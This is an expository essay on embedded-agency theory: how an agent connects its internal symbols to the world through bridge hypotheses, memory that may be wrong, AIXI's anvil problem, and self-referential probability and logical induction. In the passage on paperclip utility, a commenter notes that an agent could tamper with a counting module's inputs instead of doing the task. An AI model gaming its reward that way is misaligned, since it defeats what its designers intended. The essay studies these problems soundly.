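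Ismail's version of the supermarket story has a similar gap. His agent follows the directive that whenever it is messy, it should fix the mess. It learns that someone called $c_1$, the author of a certain paper, is messy, but does nothing. When it adds the premise $I=c_1$, it infers that it is messy itself, and the directive takes effect. The shopper and the author are the same person, but a copy is a separate agent, so the premise about copies has to equate the agents' actions and not the agents themselves.

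The premise can be a matter of degree. Suppose the agent believes that the copy will match its action with probability $p$, whichever act it chooses. Cooperating is then worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $p+5(1-p)$, so cooperating is better if $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The agent might estimate $p$ from records of how often $A_{past}$ matched the other player's action. But these records can mislead, because two players who both cooperate on sunny days will have matched every time, even if neither would switch when the other did.

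A causal decision theorist could also accept that the two actions will match but reject the premise in this form, because a causal agent holds the copy's action fixed while comparing its own actions. An agent that uses basic symbols can adopt the premise or not, whereas an updateless agent counts anything that depends on its program's output as part of what it is choosing.

That freedom can help or hurt the player. In Kosoy's anti-Newcomb problem, a player without the premise doesn't mistake the simulated updateless agent for itself, so it takes both boxes and does better than an updateless player would. But if the predictor runs a copy of this player, the player still takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

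If the copy is exact, neither agent can tell which of the two it is, as with Lewis's gods. Each uses $A_{now}$ for its own output. They can cooperate without knowing which one they are, because the premise is true for both.

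## Axioms that connect the symbols to observations

The premise about copies is one of several assumptions an agent needs before it can use its basic symbols to reason about the world. For example, it needs a bridging axiom to infer from $A_{now}=1$ that its hand will press a particular key, or to infer from a 1 in its memory that it picked 1 yesterday.

### Five kinds of axiom

The following classification is illustrative, not a published scheme. $O_{now}$ is the agent's present input, $W_{now}$ is the state of the world, $R_{now}$ is the record the agent finds in its memory, $E_{now}$ is the event its choice brings about, and $C$ is the output of another system.

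| Kind | Axiom | In the three-day example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | $O_{now}=o \rightarrow W_{now}=w$ | If the input is 0, today's signal is 0. |
| Memory | $R_{now}=a \rightarrow A_{past}=a$ | If the record is 1, the agent picked 1 yesterday. |
| Motor | $A_{now}=a \rightarrow E_{now}=e_a$ | If the agent chooses 1, its hand presses key 1. |
| Succession | $A_{next}$ on day $t$ is $A_{now}$ on day $t+1$ | On day 1, "my next action" is the one the agent will choose on day 2. |
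| Copy | $A_{now}=C$ | A second agent with the same program and signal picks the same number. |

In the sensory and memory axioms, the agent reasons from effect to cause. It infers the signal from the input the signal produced, and the past action from the record the action produced. If the record is sometimes wrong, the agent may know how often each action leaves a wrong record, but it still has to work out how likely each action is given the record.

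A motor axiom runs from cause to effect, and the agent needs it for acts it will reject as well as the one it chooses. The axiom has to specify what would happen if the agent took the act. An ordinary "if … then" statement isn't enough, as the five-and-ten problem showed.

A motor axiom can also fail while the memory axiom holds. Suppose the agent chooses 1 on day 1, but its hand slips and presses key 0. The record will be 1 if the memory stores choices and 0 if it stores movements. $A_{past}$ refers to the choice, but the penalty for changing presumably depends on which key the agent pressed. The agent therefore has to know whether its memory stores choices or movements.

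The succession axiom can fail, even though it looks like a definition. If someone switches the agent off overnight, there is no action tomorrow for $A_{next}$ to refer to, and if someone copies the agent, there are two. In the discussion of *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a commenter suggested that people's sense of personal identity works like this kind of axiom, because it determines whose experiences they expect to have tomorrow. Others pointed out that adopting a different axiom doesn't change the facts. If you decide that only a lottery winner will count as you, someone who remembers being you will still wake up tomorrow having lost the lottery.

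### Where the source code is running

An agent that works from its source code needs a bridging axiom too. Suppose it proves that its program returns 1 when its memory is $m$ and the signal is 0. This is a fact about a program, and it matters to the keyboard only if something in the physical world is running that program. The agent needs to connect its source code $z$ to a physical process at some place $\ell$:

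$$\mathrm{Runs}(\ell, z).$$

This *location axiom* has to specify which physical states count as which inputs and outputs. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only if both of its input voltages are high. If a high voltage means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes "and". If a high voltage means 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same circuit computes "or". Bensinger similarly argues that an AI examining its own transistors under a microscope would still need a hypothesis about whether a positive voltage corresponds to the 1 or the 0 that it finds by introspection.

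Supporters of updateless decision theory replied that their agent could find itself without a separate axiom. One commenter imagined a world program that contains a computer running the agent's code. While proving what its possible outputs would lead to, the agent may notice that certain events in the world depend on each other just as its outputs depend on its inputs, and so find the transistors it runs on.

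The proof would replace a guess about a particular place with a general criterion for what counts as running a program, but there is no agreed criterion. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) lists what it means for a world to "embed" an algorithm as an open problem. The commenter also saw a problem with the agent's goals. If the agent is supposed to make paperclips, its utility function has to identify paperclips in the world program, but we know only how we perceive them. Someone suggested defining utility by the output of a module that counts paperclips, but the commenter answered that the agent might then tamper with the module's inputs instead of making paperclips.

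Another participant doubted that an agent needs its exact source code to recognise itself. People have an incomplete and partly false picture of themselves, yet they can usually find themselves in a description of the world once someone points them to roughly the right part. Someone replied that this would be a good ability to give an AI, but that nobody yet knows how to express it mathematically.

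### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger calls a bridging rule a *bridge hypothesis* if the agent gives it a probability and revises it in the light of evidence. Cai, his imaginary agent in a grid of tiles, sees patches of colour and takes them to show the four tiles next to it. Two hypotheses explain everything it has seen so far:

- On hypothesis A, black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. This bridge is simple, but the laws of physics need several exceptions for tiles caught between others.
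- On hypothesis B, the only law is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. But the bridge needs an exception, because a grey tile above Cai looks as if it were black.

The two hypotheses predict different future colours, so Cai has to decide how much complexity to allow in its physics and how much in its bridge. An agent that allows any bridge, however complicated, could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some experience. If the agent instead insists on the simplest possible bridge, it would wrongly conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations.

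Bridge hypotheses can also concern the agent's own machinery. If an AI can sense how much memory it is using, it learns that the universe contains a machine with at least that much memory. A bridge that links a decision to the resulting behaviour is a motor axiom. Bridges can also link one sense to another. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (Bensinger, 2014) gives the example of seeing yellow whenever one tastes a particular chemical.

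The five kinds above are bridge axioms in a broad sense, but Bensinger uses the term only for a rule that the agent cannot doubt. He opposes building such rules into an AI because its designers aren't certain how its perceptions arise from physics, and making the AI more stubborn wouldn't give it better grounds for certainty. A fixed rule is especially risky if the AI's hardware is likely to change. Bensinger acknowledges that his own proposal has a similar weakness, because it permanently divides hypotheses into "physical" and "bridge" ones. A framework that suits one kind of brain might fail after the agent expands its visual system onto new hardware.

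In the follow-up post, Bensinger considers whether an agent that fully understood the world could drop the bridges. He argues that it couldn't, because perceptions and hypotheses have different roles, and the agent uses the first to update the second. Without hypotheses, Cai would see colours but never expect any. Without perceptions, it could never revise its model of the world. With both but no bridge, it would collect data but never use them. He says updateless decision theory may be an exception, because it has no hypotheses that the agent updates, but he doesn't understand it well enough to judge.

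### An agent that knows only its input channel

AIXI has no bridge hypotheses about its own hardware. Its preference for short programs comes from *Solomonoff induction*, a prediction method that drops any program that gets an observation wrong. Soares compares this setup to a wall between the agent and the environment, with a small slit for observations. AIXI adds a second slit for actions. Nothing else can cross the wall, so the environment can't damage the agent.

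Suppose an anvil is about to fall on the computer that runs such an agent. Bensinger argues that the agent can't represent what will happen, because its hypotheses are programs that keep producing observations, and the end of all observations isn't another observation. One could add programs that stop, but the agent still couldn't learn from its own experience that they were right. Let $q$ be a program that has predicted every observation so far and would continue after the anvil falls. Let $q'$ be the same program with $c$ extra bits that make it stop at that point. Then

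$$\frac{\text{weight of } q'}{\text{weight of } q} = 2^{-c}$$

for as long as the agent exists, because both programs predict every observation it can make before the anvil falls. If $c$ is 10, the agent considers $q$ 1,024 times as likely as $q'$.

An agent with a location axiom can also use evidence from other computers. If it believes it is running on this computer, and it has seen others stop working after something crushed them, it can infer that its own observations would stop if this one were crushed. Bensinger adds that an accurate bridge hypothesis should specify which physical states go with no observations. The agent has to get this right in advance, since it can't update after it has been destroyed.

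One commenter thought that AIXI would form a bridge without being told to. The shortest program that predicts its input might simulate the physical world, with state $S(t)$ at time $t$, and compute the observation as $f(S(t))$, where $f$ reads off the state of the machine's input. But the agent may still make the wrong prediction about the anvil. If $f$ returns the electric field at certain points, those points will still have an electric field after the capacitors are gone, and the agent will expect to keep observing it. The commenter noted that an agent with very low rewards might even prefer this outcome, because it would expect rewards closer to the average afterwards.

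A commenter on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014) suggested that an ordinary agent could think of its destruction as a state in which it can never earn rewards again. Humans also start out thinking of mind and body as separate, and later learn that drugs and injuries affect the mind. This is a fair reply about the anvil, because an agent that expects no reward after the anvil falls on it will avoid the anvil, whether or not it understands why the rewards stop. Bensinger answered that an agent needs to know much more about the physical conditions of its computations than when they will end.

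Soares's *Heating Up game* shows why. A box contains ten prizes. The agent can take one prize with action $P$, or crack the box open with action $X$ and take all ten, but working out how to do $X$ takes a very long calculation. A thermometer in the box measures the agent's heat, and the box destroys the prizes if the reading gets too high. An agent that calculates for hours before doing $X$ gets nothing, while an agent that somehow finds the answer with little computation gets ten prizes for the same action. In AIXI's model, the environment responds only to actions, so both agents would have to get the same reward. An agent with basic symbols would need a further motor axiom connecting how long it deliberates to how much heat it produces.

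Giving an ideal agent realistic computational limits doesn't solve the problem. Soares considers a version that examines only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Examining them all takes the agent more than $t$ steps per turn, so any world that contains it must also run for more than $t$ steps per turn. The agent therefore gives probability 0 to every world in which it exists. It also can't represent an equally powerful copy of itself, and Meulemans and colleagues note that the same is true of AIXI.

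### Kosoy's physicalist alternative

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, each hypothesis is about both the results of computations and the physical state of the universe, rather than about what lies behind an agent's input channel. Different hypotheses can describe physical states in different terms, so the agent doesn't have to begin with the right theory of physics. An operation called the *bridge transform* takes a hypothesis and determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running. The agent can use the result to locate itself.

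A calculator's display depends on the result of 317 × 29, but nothing about a rock does. To use this difference, the agent has to be able to consider what the display would show if the result were different, which it can't do if it is already certain that the result is 9,193. The theory therefore uses *infra-Bayesian* hypotheses, which allow a set of probability distributions where the agent doesn't know enough to settle on one. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

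This is closer to the source-code approach than to the symbol-based one, since the agent looks for its own computation among those the universe runs. It replaces separate rules for eyes, memory and hands with one general rule about computation and physics. That rule would also cover the anvil, because a crushed computer no longer runs the agent's program. But the theory is idealised, and a bounded agent couldn't consider every computation and every hypothesis about the universe.

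### A record that may be wrong

In the three-day example, a fixed axiom and an uncertain one can lead to different choices. Suppose it is day 2 and the signal is 0. The agent's record lists 1 as yesterday's action. Before looking at the record, the agent used its model of its own behaviour to assign a probability of 0.8 to having picked 0. It also knows that this record is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whichever action it took. Later records are reliable, so day 3 is still worth an expected 1.3 points if the agent picks 0 today and 3.7 if it picks 1.

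Let $q$ be the probability that yesterday's action was 0. With the usual 4 points for a match and 3-point penalty for a change, the two acts are worth

$$\text{pick 0: } 4 - 3(1-q) + 1.3 = 2.3 + 3q, \qquad \text{pick 1: } -3q + 3.7.$$

Picking 0 is better if $q$ is above 7/30, or about 0.23.

If the agent treats the memory axiom as certain, $q$ is 0. Picking 0 is then worth 2.3 and picking 1 is worth 3.7, so it picks 1. If it treats the record as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

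$$q = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31.$$

Picking 0 is now worth 3.22 and picking 1 is worth 2.78, so the agent picks 0. The record still makes it more likely than not that yesterday's action was 1, but not likely enough to justify giving up 4 certain points today.

| How the agent treats the record | $q$ | Pick 0 | Pick 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
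| As certainly right | 0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 1 |
| As wrong 10% of the time, with its model of yesterday | 0.31 | 3.22 | 2.78 | 0 |
| As wrong 10% of the time, with both actions equally likely beforehand | 0.10 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 1 |
| As worthless | 0.8 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

By its own probabilities, the agent loses about 0.45 points on average if it trusts the record outright. This loss is small, and the fixed axiom is easier to use because the agent doesn't have to store an error rate or a model of yesterday. If the error rate is below about 7 per cent, both methods lead to the same choice, so a bounded agent with a good memory might reasonably trust it.

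The fixed axiom causes more harm when something contradicts it. If the agent trusts the record and picks 1, but yesterday's action was really 0, it loses 3 points that it was certain it would keep. The agent can't use Bayes' rule to revise its beliefs, because it gave this event a probability of 0 and would have to divide by 0.

An agent could also learn the error rate by playing the three-day game many times and using the penalties to work out whether each record had been right. For example, when it picks 0 on a signal of 0, a score of 4 means that the previous action was 0, and a score of 1 means that it was 1. If the agent starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, after $n$ correct records and no wrong ones it should assign probability $1/(n+2)$ to the next record being wrong. With the numbers above, it would pick 0 until it had seen 13 correct records in a row and follow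 the record from then on.

### When the environment can change the memory

The 10 per cent error rate assumes that mistakes happen at random. But an agent's memory is part of the physical world, so something else could change it systematically. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents with unlimited computing power whose environment can write anything into their memory but leaves their programs unchanged.

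Such an agent can sometimes prove that its memory is false. It works out what its own policy would have done given the observations in its memory, and compares the result with the recorded actions. If they differ, someone has altered the history. In the three-day example, an agent that chooses optimally would pick 0 on day 1 if the signal was 0. If its memory contains a signal of 0 and an action of 1, at least one of those records must be wrong. An agent with only basic symbols and no source code can make this comparison only if it has some other model of how it acts, and the figure of 0.8 in the example is a weak substitute for the full check.

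Orseau and Ring prove that the check can fail, because an environment can keep changing the history without the agent ever finding an inconsistency. For example, the environment lets the agent act for ten steps, deletes the last five, and changes the final observation that remains. The agent's recorded actions still match its policy, because each was its real response to the observations before it. The environment then repeats the process, so the number of changes grows in proportion to time.

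An agent with a reliable clock would notice some changes to its memory. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that a clock still wouldn't protect agents that maximise reward or the accuracy of their predictions. In some environments these agents settle into predictable behaviour, so the environment could switch an agent's memory back and forth between a history of always observing 0 and one of always observing 1, filling in the actions the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring expect an agent that seeks knowledge to do better, because its actions stay unpredictable and are therefore hard to forge. Encryption isn't a general solution, since some environments don't let the agent write to its own memory.

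They also prove that an agent in such a world may need to act at random. Suppose the environment records the agent's second action, then gives a reward of 1 for any other action and 0 for repeating it. After each step with no reward, it resets the agent's memory to the same state. A deterministic agent always acts the same way in that state, so it never gets a reward. With two possible actions, an agent that tosses a coin gets 1 about half the time. The result requires an environment built to exploit the agent's memory, so it doesn't show that random choices are better in ordinary life.

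These agents are allowed to know their own policy. If the environment could change the code as well, an agent couldn't assume that its earlier self would have acted as it does now. Orseau and Ring leave this case open, along with the question of how an agent that acts at random could check its history.

### Whether learned axioms start a regress

An agent that knows its memory may be false has to estimate how likely its present memory is, which depends on what it did before. Orseau and Ring found that this reasoning is circular. To choose an action, the agent simulates what it will do with its next memory. That later self won't know which memory came before, so it has to simulate itself in every possible earlier state, including the present one.

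They avoid the circle by leaving the agent's policy out of the estimate and counting all possible action sequences equally. If $N_q(t,m)$ is the number of sequences of $t$ actions after which environment $q$ leaves the agent with memory $m$, the probability of $m$ is

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma} \cdot \frac{N_q(t,m)}{|\mathcal{A}|^t}.$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior probability of the environment, $\gamma_t/\Gamma$ is the weight given to step $t$, and $|\mathcal{A}|^t$ is the number of possible action sequences of length $t$. The agent no longer has to simulate its past self, but it also ignores what it knows about how it tends to act. In the three-day example, it gives each of yesterday's two possible actions a probability of 0.5 before looking at the record. It then picks 1 (third row of the table), although with its own model of yesterday it would pick 0. Orseau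 and Ring suspect that there is no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

Learning a bridging axiom seems to start a different regress. To learn how often its records are wrong, the agent has to keep a tally of past mistakes, and the tally is another record. It would need a second axiom to trust the tally, and a third for the evidence behind the second.

Bensinger's remarks about priors suggest that the agent doesn't need an endless series of axioms, because at some point its dynamics use the tally without consulting a further belief about it. Every agent needs some initial assumptions, which are defined by what its algorithm does in its very first updates. An agent with nothing that acts as a prior would fail to work rather than be open-minded, like a calculator with no fixed rules for arithmetic. Another commenter, asked whether agents can do without bridges, proposed starting with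 an innate model of reality that already contains bridging rules and translating every new hypothesis into its terms.

An agent that stops the regress may still stop at a false assumption. Suppose its records are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and each entry in its tally has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The tally will then show an error rate of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent. This does no harm in the day 2 example, because the agent picks 0 either way. But if only 1 per cent of the records were wrong, the same tally would show 10.8 per cent, and the agent would pick 0 when it should have followed the record. It could discover the mistake only if its starting assumptions also allowed for errors in the tally.

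## Representing one's own past, present and future beliefs

On day 2 of the three-day example, the agent assigned probability 0.8 to having picked 0 the day before. After looking at its unreliable record, it lowered this to 0.31. Some decisions depend on probabilities that the agent no longer has or doesn't have yet, so it needs symbols for them too. Let $P_0$ be its prior, $P_{now}$ its present probabilities, and $P_{next}$ its probabilities at the next step.

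An updateless agent needs $P_0$. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads has $P_{now}(\text{heads})=1$, so paying looks like a plain loss of \$100. The argument for paying uses $P_0(\text{heads})=1/2$.

A planner needs $P_{next}$ to predict its own later choices. On day 2, with a signal of 0, the agent picks 0 if its probability of having picked 0 on day 1 is above 7/30. To predict that choice on day 1, it has to predict this probability, even if it expects the probability to be misleading. Suppose it picks 0 on day 1 and learns that a fault will write 1 in its record. By day 2 it will have forgotten about the fault and will assign a probability of 0.31 to having picked 0. That is above 7/30, so on day 1 it can predict that it will pick 0 again if the signal is 0.

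When a step ends, $P_{next}$ becomes $P_{now}$, just as $A_{next}$ becomes $A_{now}$. $P_0$ always refers to the same probabilities.

The agent can get at these probabilities in three ways:

- It can store them. A full table for 20 yes-or-no facts has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, entries, and an agent that keeps its prior as well as its present probabilities needs two such tables. It can't store $P_{next}$ before it knows what it will observe, unless it keeps a table for every possible observation.
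- It can recompute them from its source code. Running the code on the agent's starting memory gives $P_0$, and running it on the memory it would have after each observation gives the possible values of $P_{next}$. This saves memory but takes time. It also needs a time limit. An agent might give a probability of 0.1 to some distant digit of π being 7 after thinking for a second, and 0 or 1 after thinking for an hour, so its code alone doesn't determine what its prior was.
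- It can use a primitive symbol and store only a few facts about it. For counterfactual mugging, $P_0(\text{heads})=1/2$ is enough. This is much the cheapest method, but the agent can't work out its prior for anything else from that fact.

### A sentence about its own probability

Write $\mathbb{P}(\varphi)$ for the probability that the agent actually gives to a sentence $\varphi$, and $P_{now}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)$ for the term in its language that is supposed to refer to this number. If the language includes arithmetic, the diagonal lemma provides a sentence $G$ for which the agent can prove

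$$G \leftrightarrow P_{now}(\ulcorner G \urcorner) < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

$G$ is true if and only if the agent gives it a probability below one half. Suppose the agent knows its own probabilities exactly, so that whenever $\mathbb{P}(\varphi)=r$, it is certain that $P_{now}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)=r$.

- If $\mathbb{P}(G)$ is below 1/2, the agent is certain that it is. It is therefore certain of $G$, so $\mathbb{P}(G)=1$.
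- If $\mathbb{P}(G)$ is 1/2 or more, the agent is certain of that. It is therefore certain that $G$ is false, so $\mathbb{P}(G)=0$.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no agent with consistent probabilities can know all of them exactly in such a language. The argument resembles the one about the program $D$, which did the opposite of whatever a predictor predicted, except that this agent isn't trying to contradict a prediction.

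A primitive symbol doesn't avoid the problem by itself. The argument uses only the link between the symbol and the number, so it applies equally to a symbol that abbreviates a description of the agent's program. An agent avoids the problem if its language can't refer to its own sentences. The three-day agent, for example, needs probabilities only for signals and actions.

### Belief as a predicate of sentences

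Logicians found the same difficulty in belief and knowledge without probabilities. Most logics of belief treat "the agent believes that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence as "not" does. Belief can instead be a *predicate*, which applies to the number that encodes the sentence. A predicate is more expressive, because it lets the agent state that it believes every sentence on some list, but the diagonal lemma then applies to it.

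Richard Montague proved in 1963 that a knowledge predicate $K$ leads to a contradiction if whatever the agent knows is true and the agent knows everything the theory can prove. Take a sentence $D$ equivalent to $\neg K(\ulcorner D \urcorner)$. If the agent knew $D$, $D$ would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know $D$, which means $D$ is true. But this is a proof of $D$, so the agent does know it.

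Beliefs can be false, so Richmond Thomason's 1980 theorem starts from different assumptions. The agent believes basic arithmetic and everything that follows logically from its beliefs. If it believes a sentence, it believes that it does. For each sentence, it also believes that if it believes the sentence, the sentence is true. Write $B$ for belief and let $D$ be equivalent to $\neg B(\ulcorner D \urcorner)$. The agent believes that if it believed $D$, then $D$ would be true and it wouldn't believe $D$. It concludes that it doesn't believe $D$, and therefore that $D$ is true. It then believes $D$, so it believes that it believes $D$, which contradicts its earlier conclusion. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the agent believes everything. The obvious assumption to give up is that the agent believes it is never wrong.

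However, even modest confidence in one's own beliefs can lead to contradiction. In the standard logic of belief, the agent never believes a contradiction, and since it believes all theorems of the logic, it believes this about itself. Ahrenbach (2024), in the preprint *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, uses Löb's theorem to show that such an agent believes a contradiction once the logic includes self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach argues against leaving those sentences out, because people understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2" and because theories of common knowledge already contain sentences that refer to themselves. The second reason is weaker, because common knowledge involves sentences like "it is raining, and everybody knows this sentence", which standard logics can handle without contradiction.

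Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, avoids the contradiction by assuming less about a primitive symbol, $\Box$, which means "assertible", or roughly that a sentence has a perfect justification. One axiom allows the step from $A$ to $\Box A$, but no axiom allows the step from $\Box A$ to $A$. The system also doesn't assume that every sentence containing $\Box$ is either true or false. Let $L$ be equivalent to $\neg\Box L$. If $L$ held, the axiom would make it assertible, but by definition it would not be assertible, so $L$ is false. Deriving a contradiction from this would require one of the two assumptions that Weaver leaves out.

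Weaver wanted to solve a practical problem. Suppose a machine may act only when it has proved some sentence $A$, and its assistant, which reasons by the same rules, reports a proof of $A$. By Löb's theorem, the machine can't in general infer $A$ from the fact that $A$ is provable, so it has to check the proof line by line. An agent that finds a note saying it proved $A$ yesterday would have the same problem. The simplest remedy, letting the machine act on "$A$ is provable" as well as on $A$, doesn't cover the case where it proves only that $A$ is either true or provable, even though both possibilities should allow it to act. In Weaver's system, the machine can prove that every theorem of the system is assertible, and it can treat assertibility as permission to act.

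### A probability symbol with a margin of error

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for an agent to have almost exact knowledge of its own probabilities. Their paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, starts from a theorem of Alfred Tarski, which implies that a language rich enough for arithmetic can't contain a predicate that holds of exactly its true sentences. The excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two common responses. One is to discuss truth only in a separate language. The other is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false, but this leaves many useful sentences, as well as the paradoxical ones, without a truth value. Christiano and his co-authors instead add a primitive symbol $P$ for the agent's own probabilities.

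They require the agent's probabilities to be *coherent*. This means that one can spread a total weight of 1 over all the complete ways in which the language's sentences could be true or false together, and $\mathbb{P}(\varphi)$ is the weight of those in which $\varphi$ is true. They link the symbol $P$ to the real probabilities by a *reflection principle*. For every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

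$$a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{P}\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.3, it is certain that this probability is between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001. But it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.3.

This avoids the earlier contradiction about $G$, because the agent can't tell whether its own probability for $G$ is below 1/2. If $\mathbb{P}(G)$ were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of that and hence of $G$. If it were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that $G$ is false. So $\mathbb{P}(G)$ must be exactly 1/2. The agent is then certain that $P(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$ is extremely close to 1/2, but gives probability 1/2 to its being below 1/2.

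To prove that such probabilities exist for all sentences at once, Christiano and his co-authors use a fixed-point theorem. The idea is easiest to see for $G$ alone. Suppose the agent believes that its probability for $G$ is close to $x$, in the sense of the reflection principle. The probabilities it could then give to $G$ are

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \{1\} & \text{if } x < 1/2,\\ [0,1] & \text{if } x = 1/2,\\ \{0\} & \text{if } x > 1/2. \end{cases}$$

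The agent is right about itself if $x$ is one of the values in $f(x)$, which happens only at $x=1/2$. With exact self-knowledge, $f(1/2)$ would contain only 0, so no $x$ would be in $f(x)$.

In the full proof, $x$ is an assignment of probabilities to sentences, and $f(x)$ is the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement of the form $a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b$ that is true of $x$. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some $x$ belongs to $f(x)$. The theorem requires that if assignments $x_n$ converge to $x$, and members $y_n$ of $f(x_n)$ converge to $y$, then $y$ belongs to $f(x)$. Strict inequalities ensure this, because any such statement that is true of $x$ is also true of $x_n$ for all large enough $n$, so $y_n$, and therefore $y$, must give it probability 1. The proof doesn't give a method for calculating the fixed point.

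The solution has odd consequences. Let $H$ be a sentence equivalent to $P(\ulcorner H \urcorner)<1$. The agent must be certain of $H$, because if $\mathbb{P}(H)$ were below 1, the agent would be certain that it was, and therefore certain of $H$, which is a contradiction. By the reflection principle, the agent is then certain that $P(\ulcorner H \urcorner)$ is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. *Countable additivity*, a standard rule of probability, implies that an agent certain of each of these statements is certain of them all together. The agent is therefore certain that $P(\ulcorner H \urcorner)$ is less than 1 but closer to 1 than any ordinary fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that the agent must then give probability 0 to the possibility that the only whole numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Without countable additivity, one can construct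 probabilities that avoid this result.

According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, an agent whose probabilities are coherent and obey the reflection principle must assign probability 0 to the statement that its probabilities are coherent and obey a version of that principle.

*How to express self-referential probability* instead gives some sentences only a range of probabilities. For a troublesome sentence, the theory may establish only that the probability is somewhere from 0 to 1. The agent can also know its own probabilities if the principle of self-knowledge uses a truth predicate instead of applying directly to every sentence. This avoids the contradiction, but an agent that has to act on a sentence would learn very little from a range of 0 to 1.

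### Beliefs as market prices

An agent can also refer to its probabilities by describing the program that calculates them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives such a program. A sentence about the program's probabilities on day $n$ is a sentence about the output of a computation. Arithmetic can already express such sentences, so the language doesn't need a primitive symbol for the probabilities.

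The program treats each probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. Each day the program sets new prices while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. For example, suppose a share in "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" always cost 30 cents. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sold a share each day would average 20 cents of profit per share. Prices for distant digits therefore have to approach 10 cents, even though the digits are already fixed.

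To set the prices, Garrabrant and colleagues combine the traders into one large trader, including more of them each day. They then look for prices at which the large trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars from its trades on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true, so its gains over all days total at most \$1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, as long as traders adjust their orders gradually when prices change.

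This also determines the prices of sentences like $G$. For each day $n$, let $G_n$ be true if and only if the price of $G_n$ on day $n$ is below 50 cents. If traders could tell that the price would be below 50 cents, they would know that $G_n$ was true and buy it, which would push the price up. If they could tell that it would be higher, they would sell. The price therefore approaches 50 cents as $n$ grows. Each day's price is a definite number, so $G_n$ is either true or false, but no efficient trader can reliably predict which.

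Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent." If you become confident that the claim is true, you have a reason to lower your probability, and if you become confident that it is false, you have a reason to raise it. As 10 o'clock approaches, your probability settles so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell which side the scanner will find it on. After 10 o'clock, you can settle the question by looking at the result.

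A logical inductor also learns what its other prices are. Take a sequence of sentences $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ that a program can write down efficiently. If the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is between $a$ and $b$, and more than a small margin away from both, the inductor assigns a probability close to 1 to the statement that this price is between $a$ and $b$. The margin and the gap between that probability and 1 both shrink towards 0 as $n$ grows. This guarantee applies only in the long run, not to any particular day.

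As for later beliefs, the inductor's present probability for a sentence approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. It also comes to trust its later self. Roughly,

$$\mathbb{E}_{now}\big(\varphi \mid P_{later}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

So even if the agent now thinks $\varphi$ is unlikely, it gives $\varphi$ a probability of at least about 0.95 conditional on one day giving $\varphi$ a probability above 0.95.

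The inductor's trust in its later beliefs has a sensible exception. Let $\varphi$ be true if and only if the inductor will give it a probability below 0.5 on some later day. Conditional on that later probability being exactly 0.5, the inductor gives $\varphi$ a very low probability, because 0.5 is not below 0.5. Conditional only on the later probability being extremely close to 0.5, it gives $\varphi$ a probability of roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the present self limited-precision access to its later beliefs. This limit is similar to the small error that Christiano and his co-authors allow for present beliefs.

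### Trusting one's later beliefs

Logical inductors trust their later beliefs because they will have seen more proofs and thought for longer. In his 1984 paper *Belief and the Will*, Bas van Fraassen argued that any rational agent should defer to its later beliefs. His principle, also known as *Reflection*, is

$$P_{now}\big(A \mid P_{next}(A)=r\big) = r.$$

If you are certain that tomorrow you will think rain 70 per cent likely, you should think it 70 per cent likely today. If you aren't sure what you will think, today's probability should be the average of the probabilities you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. For example, if you draw balls from an urn with five red and five white ones, without putting them back, your probability that the second ball will be red starts at 1/2. After the first draw it will be 4/9 if that ball was red and 5/9 if it was white, and the average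 of these is 1/2.

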